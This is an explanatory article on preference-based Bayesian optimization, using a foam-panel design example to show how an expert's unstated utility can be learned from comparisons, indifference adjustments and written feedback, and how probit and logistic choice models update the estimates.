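# Learning an expert's unstated preferences in a design loop: when to ask for a comparison and when to run an experiment

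## The problem: a goal the expert can recognise but not state

Preference-based design optimization is a group of methods for finding a good design when a person's judgement is the only measure of quality. An AI system shows the person two options at a time, estimates what they value from their choices, and uses that estimate to decide which designs to simulate or build next. The methods combine a psychological theory of choice from the 1920s with the statistical models engineers use to plan expensive experiments. Researchers have applied them to computer graphics, robot controllers and simulated vehicle design.

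A materials team is developing a foam panel. The team controls the recipe, which includes variables such as foam density, curing temperature and the share of filler. Each recipe produces a panel with a particular stiffness and weight. The lead engineer can look at the test results for two panels and say which she prefers, but she cannot write a formula for how much extra weight a given gain in stiffness is worth. In this example, she is the *expert*, a recipe is a *design*, and the stiffness and weight it produces are its *outcome*. Asking her to choose between two panels is a *comparison*, and making or simulating a panel to find out its properties is an *experiment*.

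### Knowledge that the expert cannot put into words

The engineer's knowledge is tacit, the word Polanyi (1962) used in *Tacit Knowing* for "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance but may have no idea how, or a wrong idea. People recognise a face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentions that British police used a kit of 550 facial features to assemble a suspect's likeness with a witness's help. Even with so many features, the likeness served only as one clue among others.

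Tacit knowledge can be conscious, and an observer can recover part of it. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not state the principles that keep him upright. An observer who films a skilled worker can identify some of the movements that make up the skill. A *utility function* gives a higher number to whatever the expert prefers, and a *tacit utility* is one that shows in her choices but that she cannot state. A utility function that a system fits to those choices is an outside record similar to the film, and Polanyi thought such records are always incomplete. He also argued that attending to the parts of a skill one by one disrupts the performance, which is a reason to be wary of asking an expert to value each property separately. He argued from everyday examples, however, and did not measure the effect in designers.

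### Why asking for weights tends to fail

The usual way to turn several properties into one score is a weighted sum. For the foam panel this would be stiffness minus *c* times weight, where the engineer supplies *c*. Suppose that the team has made three panels:

| Panel | Stiffness (N/mm) | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 30 | 1.2 |
| C | 40 | 1.4 |

She prefers B to A because A bends too easily. She also prefers B to C because B is stiff enough and C is heavier. For B to outscore A, 30 − 1.2*c* must exceed 20 − 1.0*c*, so *c* must be below 50. For B to outscore C, 30 − 1.2*c* must exceed 40 − 1.4*c*, so *c* must be above 50. No value of *c* fits both choices, although both are sensible. A formula whose slope changes somewhere near 30 N/mm would fit, but she would have to know that the slope changes and where.

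Practitioners report the same difficulty. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* that weights are hard to assign when objectives compete. De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Capture Human Preference* that a cost formula written by an expert for tuning a robot disagreed with some of that expert's choices, even after the researchers adjusted its weights to fit the trials the expert rated highest.

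Asking the expert to rate each design out of ten avoids the need for a formula but brings other problems. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, note that a person's scale drifts over time and that early examples anchor later scores. They recommend comparisons because people judge differences better than absolute amounts, a claim they take from older psychological research and do not test themselves.

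### The formal problem

Write *x* for a design, a list of *d* settings, and *X* for the set of designs that the team could make. A function *f* turns each design into an outcome, a list of *k* properties. The utility function *g* turns an outcome into a single number. The task is to find the design that solves

max *g*(*f*(*x*)) over all *x* in *X*.

The expert prefers design *x* to design *x*′ exactly when *g*(*f*(*x*)) is greater than *g*(*f*(*x*′)). The *regret* is the utility of the best possible design minus the utility of the design the system finally recommends.

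Both functions are unknown at the start. The team can learn *f* only by experiment. Yu and colleagues describe a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 settings, with each experiment taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars. Ten settings with six levels each allow about 60 million recipes. The expert carries *g* in her head, and the system can learn about it only from her choices.

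Writing the problem as *g*(*f*(*x*)) assumes that the expert's preferences depend only on the listed properties of a design. If the engineer also cares how the surface feels, but nobody measures that, two panels with equal stiffness and weight get the same utility, and her firm preference for one of them looks random.

### Predicting outcomes and choosing experiments

Since nobody can test 60 million recipes, the system needs a *surrogate model*: a cheap statistical model that predicts the results of untested designs and attaches a margin of error to each prediction. The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Two ingredients define it. One is a mean function, the best guess before any data arrive. The other is a kernel, which sets how closely the values at two designs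 move together. Brochu and colleagues start with the kernel

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−½‖*x* − *x*′‖²),

which equals 1 for identical designs and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. Let *y* be the list of results so far, *K* the table of kernel values between tested designs, and **k** the list of kernel values between the new design and each tested one. With a prior mean of zero and noise-free tests, the prediction for the new design has

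mean **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y* and variance *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**k**.

Suppose stiffness varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 10 N/mm, and the only panel tested was 10 N/mm stiffer than average. For a recipe one unit away from the tested one, the kernel value is 0.61, so the model predicts a stiffness 6.1 N/mm above average, with a standard deviation of 8.0. For a recipe three units away, the kernel value is 0.01, so the model predicts roughly average stiffness with a standard deviation of 10, nearly the same as it would without the test.

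*Bayesian optimization* uses these predictions to pick experiments. An *acquisition function* scores every untested design, and the team tests the one with the highest score, adds the result to the surrogate, and repeats the cycle. A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If stiffness were all that mattered, the expected improvement would be 1.6 N/mm for the recipe one unit away, 0.9 for the recipe three units away, and zero for the recipe already tested. The team would test the nearer recipe next, but the distant one still scores fairly well because its wide margin of error means it could turn out much better than predicted.

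Yu and colleagues found that this kind of search did better than random trials on all five of the chemistry and materials science problems they tested. After 200 trials on a catalyst for splitting water, for example, its lowest overpotential (the extra voltage the reaction needs) was 219 millivolts, against 245 for random search. The team ran the trials on models fitted to existing data instead of in a laboratory, so the comparison measures how efficiently the methods search more than how well they work with real equipment. Each problem also had a single, defined number to optimise, which the foam team does not have.

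Designs can be partly ranked without an agreed formula. Suppose a fourth panel, D, has a stiffness of 28 N/mm and weighs 1.3 kg. Panel B is both stiffer and lighter, so nobody who wants stiff, light panels would choose D. Panels A, B and C are each better than each of the others in at least one property. Their outcomes are on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes that no available design improves in one property without being worse in another. The front rules out poor designs but doesn't determine which of the rest to choose, and it grows quickly with the number of properties. Among 100 designs whose properties vary independently, on average about 5 are on the front with two properties, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five.

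### Four ways to proceed

The foam team could handle the missing formula in four ways, which place very different loads on the laboratory and on the engineer.

| Approach | What the expert does | What the experiments go on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the objective | States a formula once, at the start | One target | The formula is wrong |
| Map the Pareto front | Chooses from a menu at the end | The whole front | Most of the front is of no interest to her |
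| Preferential Bayesian optimization | Compares designs throughout | Designs for her to compare | She has to answer many questions, and to wait for results |
| Learn outcomes and utility separately | Compares outcomes, real or predicted | The part of the front she seems to like | She cares about something nobody measures |

**Writing the objective** takes the least effort of any option if the formula is right. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, gave one algorithm the true utility function as a benchmark, and none of the methods that had to learn the utility outperformed it. They add that decision-makers often cannot supply such a function.

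A formula learned from comparisons carries a similar danger if the system treats it as exact. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, give the example of a cancer patient choosing between treatments that differ in efficacy, side effects and cost, where a slow simulation predicts the results of each treatment. After a few comparisons, several utility functions may still fit her answers, and optimising for one of them can produce a treatment that suits her badly. She would do much better choosing from the best treatments under each plausible function, but a separate search for every function would take too many simulations. Astudillo and Frazier instead run one search, which scores each candidate by its expected improvement averaged over the plausible utility functions and outcomes, and still gives her several treatments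 to choose from.

**Mapping the whole Pareto front** requires almost no input from the expert until the end, but it means running experiments on panels she would never choose, such as very light ones that sag. It also works only if more (or less) of each property is always better. Lin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible.

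Astudillo and Frazier's method reached higher utility than ParEGO, a standard algorithm for mapping the front, on all five simulated problems they tested. But in one of the five, which involved placing three ambulance bases, the expert's answers brought no visible gain. A small cluster of layouts scored well under a wide range of plausible utility functions, so the initial assumption that faster responses are worth at least as much as slower ones was enough to guide the search.

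**Preferential Bayesian optimization** learns utility directly as a function of the design, without the outcome list. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) call each comparison a duel. They model the probability that *x* beats *x*′ as 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ)), where Δ is the hidden value of *x* minus that of *x*′, so a difference of 1 gives the better design a 73% chance of winning. Their estimate of the optimum is the design most likely to beat a rival drawn at random from *X*.

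Asking for comparisons works well when designs are easy to show but hard to describe. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) presents a tool for digital artists who know how a surface should look but not which renderer settings produce that look. Five people used it to find a target among 38 materials by repeatedly choosing which of two images looked closer to the target. They needed 8.6 clicks on average when the system picked images by expected improvement, and about 18 when it picked the most uncertain image or sampled the settings at random. The participants could see the target, so the study tests the search method more than it tests learning an unstated preference. In a simulated problem with six settings, 50 comparisons were too few to find the optimum, and the researchers considered more than 50 unacceptable for a real user.

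The method has a serious drawback for the foam team. The laboratory pays to measure stiffness and weight, and the engineer looks at the figures, but the system records only that B beat A. Astudillo and Frazier note that, for this reason, such methods tend to need many questions. The engineer also cannot compare two new recipes until somebody has made both panels, so she can answer only as fast as the laboratory works.

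**Learning outcomes and utility as two separate models** uses those measurements. One surrogate learns *f* from experiments and another learns *g* from comparisons. When the engineer prefers 30 N/mm at 1.2 kg to 40 N/mm at 1.4 kg, her answer is evidence about every recipe that gives similar results, including untried ones. The system can also show her predicted outcomes for panels that haven't been made, so she can answer twenty such questions while the oven is still cooling.

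Lin and colleagues tested the two-model method against the others in simulation, alternating sessions of comparisons with batches of experiments. Their simulated experts gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. On all four problems in their main tests, the two-model method with their own way of choosing questions came closest to the benchmark that knew the true utility, ahead of preferential Bayesian optimization and a multi-objective algorithm. A short outcome list cannot fully explain this result, because the two-model method also won on a problem with four settings and eight properties, where *g* has more inputs than the design has settings. Each experiment in that problem returns eight measurements, while a comparison returns a single choice.

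The simulations favour the two-model method in one respect. The simulated experts judged designs only by the listed properties, so the assumption behind *g*(*f*(*x*)) held by construction. An engineer who picks up the panels may also judge them by how they feel, which isn't on the list. A method that learns from her choices between actual designs could then capture preferences that the listed properties miss.

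### How the methods developed

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of how people choose between options, called the law of comparative judgement. Each option has an underlying value, a person perceives that value with some random error, and the person picks whichever option seems higher at that moment. Answers are therefore more consistent when the two values are further apart. The Elo ratings of chess players belong to the same family of models, but they cover a fixed list of competitors, and a design space has no such list.

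Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, removed that limit by placing a Gaussian process over the underlying values, so that a choice between two items also shifts the estimates for similar items that nobody has compared. An artist wants one good surface and doesn't need accurate estimates of her taste across thousands of bad ones, so Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh later built a system that picked images for their chance of being the best. The 2010 tutorial presented this as a form of Bayesian optimization. González and colleagues named preferential Bayesian optimization and modelled the duel between two designs directly, so that the system could choose both designs together.

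All of this work treated utility as a function of the design. Astudillo and Frazier instead separated outcomes from utility, but their experiments drew pairs at random from designs already tested and assumed that the expert makes no errors. Lin and colleagues allowed for errors, used a Gaussian process for the utility too, and had the system choose its questions, including questions about outcomes that no experiment had yet produced. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the underlying model of choice to people who cannot tell close options apart and to people with several conflicting utilities.

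### Two budgets

Once the team can ask questions without waiting for experiments, it has separate budgets for the two. In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, the expert answered 75 comparisons in three sessions of 25, and the system ran between 40 and 80 experiments depending on the problem. Real budgets can be far more uneven, because a comparison may take the engineer half a minute while a panel may take a week and cost a thousand dollars. Her patience is also limited, and comparisons take time away from her other work.

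The team needs both experiments and questions. Experiments alone would give it precise figures for dozens of panels but little idea which one the engineer wants, and questions alone would tell it what she wants but not how to make it. An extra answer or test is worth something only if it could change the design that the system recommends, and its *value of information* is the expected gain in utility from that change. Answers were worth almost nothing in the ambulance problem, and another physical test might be worth just as little to a foam team with a trustworthy simulator. If the team has a week left and can either make one more panel or ask the engineer 25 more questions, the choice depends on whether uncertainty about *f* or about *g* is more likely to be keeping it from finding a better panel.

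## Choosing what to show the expert and what to ask

If the foam team spends part of its week on questions, it still has to decide what to show the engineer, such as two recipes, two sets of test results or two predictions, and what kind of answer to ask for. These choices affect how many answers she can give in an hour and what the system can safely conclude from each one.

### Recipes, test results and predictions

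The engineer can compare recipes without anyone having to make or simulate a panel. But she has to work out for herself what each recipe would produce before she can say which she prefers, so her answer depends on her beliefs about foam as well as on what she wants. She might reject an excellent recipe because it contains a filler she has never used. Showing the design works better when its merits are visible, as with a colour scheme or the shape of a handle. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the special case in which the outcome is the design itself, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*.

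Each measured outcome requires an experiment, but even ten finished panels give 45 pairs to compare. The engineer can also handle the panels and react to unmeasured flaws, such as crumbling edges. However, she can compare only panels that have already been made. If the first ten are all far too soft, her answers show which one she dislikes least but reveal little about how she would trade stiffness against weight among good panels.

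Showing her predicted outcomes removes that limit. At half a minute each, she could make about 120 comparisons in an hour, and the system can choose the trade-offs where its estimate of her preferences is uncertain. However, some of the predicted outcomes may be unattainable. If no recipe can give 40 N/mm at 0.9 kg, her opinion of such a panel concerns a part of the utility function that the team may never use. She also can't see crumbling edges in a row of figures. Predictions also have a margin of error, which is awkward to present. If the system shows 27 N/mm for a prediction of 27 give or take 8, she answers as though the figure were certain. If it shows the range, she may pick the safer panel, so her answer also reflects her attitude to risk.

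The expert's answer can still be useful if a prediction she saw turns out to be wrong, as long as the system stores her answer with the figures she saw and not with the recipes behind them. If she prefers 27 N/mm at 1.2 kg to 21 N/mm at 1.0 kg, that remains good evidence about those two outcomes even if the first recipe later yields only 22 N/mm. Real panels are still useful as a check. If she repeatedly reverses her choice when she handles two panels that match the figures, she probably cares about something missing from the list.

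### Preference and forecast

When an engineer compares two panels, "Which do you prefer?" is a question about the engineer's goal, while "Which do you think will perform better?" is a request for a forecast. Both answers are a choice of one panel over the other, so it is easy to store them together. An expert's forecasts are valuable, and some algorithms use them to improve the surrogate for *f*, but they are not evidence about *g*.

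Suppose the engineer's utility is stiffness minus *c* times weight when stiffness is below 30 N/mm. The system assigns equal probability to *c* being 20 or 40. It shows her two recipes with their predicted results: E, at 27 N/mm and 1.2 kg, and F, at 21 N/mm and 1.0 kg. If *c* is 20, E is better by 2 units of utility. If *c* is 40, F is better by 2. Under the logistic model of choice, a difference of 2 means she has an 88% chance of choosing the better option.

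Her true *c* is 20, so she would prefer E if she believed the figures. But she has seen that filler clump before, and she expects E to reach only 22 N/mm. That would make F better, so she picks F. The system treats her choice as a preference between the figures on the screen and raises the probability that *c* is 40 from 50% to 88%. For every recipe in the range, it will now give up 4 N/mm of stiffness to save 100 grams, when she would give up only 2.

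When the laboratory tests E, it finds that the panel reaches 22 N/mm. The system corrects its model of stiffness, but its utility model is still wrong about *c*. If the system had stored her answer as a forecast, it would have lowered its prediction for E and left *c* unchanged.

The simplest precaution is to hide the recipes when asking about preferences, and to tell the engineer to take the figures as given. The team can ask for forecasts separately, with the recipes visible. Kobalczyk and colleagues make a similar separation in LILO, their system for learning from written feedback. An expert can write down beliefs about which settings work, or how a setting affects the results, as background knowledge. A language model then uses that text to propose the first batch of experiments, which the system would otherwise pick at random.

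### What one answer reveals

The engineer can answer in at least seven ways. The examples use panels A (20 N/mm, 1.0 kg), B (30 N/mm, 1.2 kg) and C (40 N/mm, 1.4 kg) from the earlier table.

| Format | Example | What one answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "B or C?" | Which has the higher utility, but not by how much |
| Choice with "no difference" | "B, C or no difference?" | An order, or that the gap is too small to matter to her |
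| Ranking | "Put these four in order" | The order of all six pairs |
| Numerical rating | "Score B out of ten" | Roughly how good B is, on a scale that may drift |
| Improvement request | "What should we improve first in A?" | Which property would raise utility fastest |
| Indifference adjustment | "How much lighter must C be to equal B?" | A rate of exchange between two properties |
| Ordinary language | "What do you think of these results?" | Anything from nothing to a rule that orders dozens of pairs |

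A forced choice between two panels carries at most one bit of information. Four panels have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to 4.6 bits. The ranking settles all six pairwise comparisons, but it carries less than six bits because some of those comparisons follow from the others. The time she takes to answer may add a little more information without another question. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) treats a quick choice as a sign of a large difference in value.

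A "no difference" button can confuse indifference with indecision. *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) lets people declare indifference when the utilities of two options differ by less than a personal threshold, so the answer still limits that difference. If the engineer can't decide, perhaps because she doesn't know whether the panel will go in a wall or a floor, her answer gives no such limit. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) aims to tell the two cases apart, and a form with separate buttons for "no difference" and "I can't say" does so directly.

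Improvement requests are the proposal of Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*. The expert looks at one outcome and names the property that most needs to improve. They interpret this as a statement about the slope of the utility function. If *g*ᵢ is the rate at which utility rises as property *i* improves, the probability that she names property *i* ahead of property *j* is

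Φ((*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the random error in her answers. With five properties, one request gives four such inequalities. The engineer would probably ask for more stiffness in panel A and less weight in panel C, and those two answers would reveal the change of slope that no single weight could express. The properties need a common scale first, because the comparison of slopes depends on whether the system counts weight in grams or kilograms. Ozaki and colleagues tested their method on benchmark functions and on tuning machine-learning models, which leaves open how consistently a human expert would give such answers.

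### Asking for an amount

In an indifference adjustment, the engineer changes one property until two options are equally good. She already prefers B to C, which under the weighted formula shows only that *c* is above 50 in that range. The system then asks how much lighter C would have to be to equal B, and she says 0.1 kg. Setting the two utilities equal gives 40 − 1.3*c* = 30 − 1.2*c*, so the estimate of *c* is 100.

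*Reducing Sample Size Requirements by Extending Discrete Choice Experiments to Indifference Elicitation* reports that, in synthetic data, adding indifference questions cut the number of responses needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about ten. The extra effort seems modest by comparison. *How much harder are indifference adjustments?* (Haidinger, Burnat, Branke and Gutjahr, 2025) describes an experiment with 83 roofing professionals. Its main result, as given in *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026), was that adjustments took only about 15% more time and cognitive effort than comparisons. At that rate, the engineer could make about 104 adjustments in an hour instead of 120 comparisons.

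Those figures measure how hard the question is, but the value of an adjustment also depends on how accurate the amount is. If the engineer's 0.1 kg could as easily have been 0.05 or 0.15, the estimate of *c* could be anywhere from 67 to 200. Branke, Corrente and colleagues (2015), in a chapter on learning from indifference answers, cite psychological experiments showing that people who match two options, as an adjustment requires, reason differently from people who choose between them, so the two kinds of answer may not fit a single utility function. The adjusted panel is also usually imaginary, so judging it raises the same problems as judging predicted outcomes. Burnat's simulations assume that adjustments are 20% noisier than comparisons, but his rule for switching between the two formats depends on how much noisier they are in a real expert.

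### Answers in ordinary language

An engineer looking at a table of results for 20 tested panels may want to write, "Anything over 1.3 kg is too heavy to lift, and I don't need more than 30 N/mm." That sentence settles the order within many of the 190 pairs of panels at once, and she would not want to go through them one by one.

LILO is built around such messages. In each round, a language model reads all the results and earlier answers, writes a few questions, and collects the expert's replies. It then goes through pairs of tested outcomes and, based on everything the expert has written, labels the one she would prefer. The system fits a Gaussian process to these labels, and a standard acquisition function picks the next experiments. Because the language model interprets the feedback but does not choose the experiments, the system keeps the uncertainty estimates that Bayesian optimization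 relies on.

It is probably sensible to have the language model compare outcomes rather than score them. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found that combined pairwise judgements from five AI models agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct AI scores did.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on problems including vehicle safety, designing a car's structure for side impacts, and indoor comfort for an office worker and for an athlete in light sportswear. It outperformed standard preference-based methods and language models that ran the whole search themselves, especially when feedback was scarce. The researchers defined the goals in these tests, such as getting as close as possible to a set of target values. A tacit goal is harder because the expert can't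 put all of it into words, and the language model may have to fill in the rest with general assumptions about what people want.

A language model's mistake can also affect more labels than a mistake in a single comparison. If the engineer picks the wrong panel once, only one label is wrong, but if the language model takes "too heavy to lift" to mean that lighter is always better, it may mislabel dozens of pairs in the same direction. The Gaussian process allows for errors in the labels but treats them as independent, so it would fit the misreading with high confidence. An easy safeguard would be to show the engineer a few of the labels and ask if they are right.

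### Do people compare more reliably than they score?

Much of the case for comparisons rests on the claim that people are better at comparing items than scoring them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants gave each item a number, while others saw pairs of items and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted the errors.

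Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. When people judged the areas of circles, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 18% of the orderings derived from their numerical estimates. The error rates were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 40% and 46% for counting spelling mistakes. Comparing was also faster: participants took a median of 31 seconds to compare people's ages from photographs and 70 seconds to estimate them, though each comparison covers two people, so the difference per answer is smaller.

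These results are weaker evidence about preferences than they first appear, because five of the seven tasks had a correct answer and so tested judgements about the world. The other two asked people to judge advertising taglines and the relevance of search results. In those two, error meant disagreement between participants, and the gaps were much smaller (29% against 31% for taglines, and 22% against 27% for search results). People with different tastes will disagree however well a question is designed, but the foam team needs to know how consistent one engineer's own answers are.

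Even when people make fewer errors in comparisons than in numerical answers, the final estimate may not be better, because a comparison contains less information than a number. Shah and colleagues pooled answers from five people at a time in three of the tasks. For city distances, the estimates from comparisons had a squared error of 0.17, against 0.33 for those from numbers, but for spelling mistakes the two formats were nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. They conclude that comparisons are better when their noise is low enough, and suggest trying both formats on a small sample first.

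*Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) tests taste more directly. Participants judged the items by three methods, then chose which of the three rankings best matched their real preferences. They most often chose the ranking built from their pairwise comparisons, regardless of the order in which they had used the methods. They had to compare every possible pair, which took longer overall than the other methods, but a system that chooses its pairs carefully would need far fewer comparisons.

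Ratings still have one clear advantage over comparisons, because they can show that both options are bad. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, suggest using ratings to find the promising items and then comparing those with each other. They simulated 100 items, with each comparison using as much of the budget as eight ratings. In their most favourable case, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. That budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and they acknowledge that nobody can give many independent ratings of the same thing. When they weighted all items equally and chose pairs at random, mixing the formats brought no gain. For one engineer with a few dozen answers to give, the useful part of the idea is probably a quick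 first pass to discard hopeless panels.

### A test of six interfaces

Few studies have compared answer formats inside a working optimization loop. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, did so with 360 people recruited online. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026. Half the participants guided a system that summarised news articles, which had four adjustable settings, and half guided one that adjusted the colours of photographs, which had five. Within each task, 30 people used each of six interfaces:

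- one rating slider for a single result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- several results, each with its own slider
- a strict ranking of several results
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties in which people could also show how far apart the results were

All six included an "I don't know" option. Each participant worked on three articles or photographs. The first four rounds used settings spread evenly over the range, then a Bayesian optimizer chose what to show. Participants could stop when they were satisfied, and the system stopped them after 20 rounds.

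The single slider did worst, and people who used it needed more rounds than those who chose between pairs. Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with distances, saying it led to the highest estimated utility in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photographs, where the estimate was 0.17 lower for pairs and 0.06 lower for the two simpler rankings. But for news summaries, the estimate was 0.23 higher for pairs, and the differences from the simpler rankings were not statistically significant.

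Estimated utility is also a doubtful measure here. A utility function learned from choices has no natural zero or unit, so its values are hard to compare between groups who gave different kinds of answers. If anything, the more direct measures favour simple pairwise comparison. People who compared pairs made each decision faster than those who ranked with distances, used about as many rounds, and were about as satisfied with the result. The main point in favour of ranking with distances was that people editing photographs rated the clarity of their feedback 14 points higher on a 100-point scale.

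Two features of the study limit what it can show about experts. Most of the people editing photographs said they were novices or had no experience. The optimizer also discarded every tie and "I don't know" in the comparison and ranking interfaces, so the study could not show how much a system might learn from those answers.

A sound default for the foam team is to ask the engineer to choose between two outcomes, with "no difference" and "I can't say" as separate options. Such choices are quick, and there is reasonably good evidence that people make them well, though most of it concerns questions of fact. Adjustments are the most promising addition, because one good answer can replace many comparisons. To test whether the engineer's adjustments are good enough, the team can ask her for ten, repeat the same ten questions a day later, and check whether the amounts agree and predict her choices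 between new pairs.

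## Estimating the utility function from the answers

After an hour of questions, the foam team has a list of pairs, each marked with the panel the engineer preferred. To plan experiments, the team needs a utility function that also covers panels she has never seen. Estimating this function requires one assumption about how her choices depend on utility and another about what shapes the function can take.

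### From utility to choices

The *probit model* is Thurstone's model of choice, with the engineer's errors of perception following a normal distribution. For two outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂,

P(expert prefers *y*₁) = Φ((*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) / (√2 *λ*)).

Here *g*(*y*₁) and *g*(*y*₂) are the true utilities, and *λ* is the standard deviation of her error in judging each one. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The √2 appears because her two errors are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, she picks the better outcome 92% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, but only 61% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

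The *logistic model* from the earlier examples replaces the normal curve with

P(expert prefers *y*₁) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)))),

where *β*, which those examples set to 1, is larger for an expert whose answers are more consistent. It follows from the same theory if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, instead of a normal one. The choice between the two rarely matters. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, show that with *β* = 1.8 the logistic curve almost coincides with a probit curve for which √2 *λ* = 1. The two differ by about two percentage points at most.

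The probit and logistic models differ more, in relative terms, on very easy pairs. With *λ* = 0.5 and a gap of 3 units, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 90,000 under the probit model and about 1 in 2,000 under the matching logistic model. If the engineer clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, it will therefore distort a probit fit more than a logistic one.

### One answer, worked by hand

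Suppose the system has no information yet about two outcomes, so it gives *g*(*y*₁) and *g*(*y*₂) independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. It must also predict the utility of *y*₃, a panel nobody has tested or shown to the engineer. The figures for *y*₃ resemble those for *y*₁, so their utilities have a correlation of 0.6, while the utilities of *y*₃ and *y*₂ are uncorrelated. As before, *λ* is 0.5. The engineer says that *y*₁ is better.

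Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for what happens to the mean utility of any outcome, and Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, extended it to any level of comparison noise:

new mean = old mean + [φ(*τ*)/Φ(*τ*)] × Cov(*g*, Δ)/*ν*.

Δ is the difference *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂), φ is the standard normal density, and Cov(*g*, Δ) is the covariance between Δ and the utility to be updated. The variance of the difference as she perceives it is *ν*² = Var(Δ) + 2*λ*², and *τ* = E(Δ)/*ν* measures how strongly the system expected *y*₁ to win. The proof treats the answer "*y*₁ is better" as the event that Δ plus a normal error is positive, then applies a known formula for the mean of one normal variable when a related one is positive.

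In the example, Var(Δ) is 1 + 1 = 2 and 2*λ*² is 0.5, so *ν*² is 2.5 and *ν* is 1.58. The two outcomes had equal expected utility before the answer, so *τ* is 0 and φ(0)/Φ(0) is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798. Dividing 0.798 by 1.58 gives 0.505, so each outcome's estimated utility changes by 0.505 times its covariance with Δ.

| Outcome | Covariance with Δ | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
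| *y*₁, the winner | 1 | +0.50 | 0.86 |
| *y*₂, the loser | −1 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| *y*₃, never shown | 0.6 | +0.30 | 0.95 |

The answer has raised the estimated utility of *y*₃, a panel that was not in the question. This is how a few dozen comparisons can guide a search through millions of recipes. The answer is only weak evidence about *y*₃, though, since the standard deviation of that estimate has barely fallen. The estimate for an outcome that resembled *y*₁ and *y*₂ equally would not have changed, because its covariance with Δ would be zero.

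The size of the hint also depends on the assumed kernel, which gives the correlation of 0.6. The kernel includes a *length scale*, which is roughly how far apart two outcomes can be before the system can infer little about one from the other. With the squared-exponential kernel introduced earlier, halving the length scale would cut the correlation from 0.6 to 0.13, and *y*₃ would rise by only 0.07. The system usually estimates length scales from the same few answers, by choosing the values that make those answers most probable.

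Surprising answers change the estimates more than expected ones. If the system had expected *y*₁ to be better by 1 unit, with everything else unchanged, choosing *y*₁ would have raised the mean for *y*₁ by 0.28, while choosing *y*₂ would have lowered it by 0.78.

### After several answers

The formula is exact only when the utilities have a normal distribution before the answer arrives, which is true for the first answer but not the second. When the laboratory measures stiffness with normally distributed errors, the updated distribution is again normal, so the system can repeat the same simple calculation after every test. A comparison multiplies the distribution by an S-shaped curve, which removes most of the probability that the rejected design is better and leaves the distribution skewed. After 40 answers, the distribution has been multiplied by 40 such curves, and computing its mean exactly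 involves a 40-dimensional normal probability, which has no simple formula.

*Laplace's approximation* finds the peak of the lopsided distribution and fits a normal curve with the same curvature there. It is fast, and Lin and colleagues used it in their simulations, but the peak of a lopsided distribution can be some way from its mean. In the worked example, it puts *y*₁ at 0.38 instead of 0.50. It then gives the engineer a 74% chance of choosing *y*₁ again if shown the same pair, instead of the correct 80%.

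*Variational inference* searches for the normal distribution that fits best overall by maximising a quantity with one term for each answer and a penalty for departing from the initial assumptions. As Haltia and colleagues point out, each answer depends on a single difference in utility, so a one-dimensional integral is enough to compute its term. The result is still symmetrical, so it can't reproduce the skew. *Expectation propagation* matches the mean and variance instead of the peak. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) describes it as the usual choice for the closely related problem of sorting items into two classes, because Laplace's approximation puts too much probability in the wrong place.

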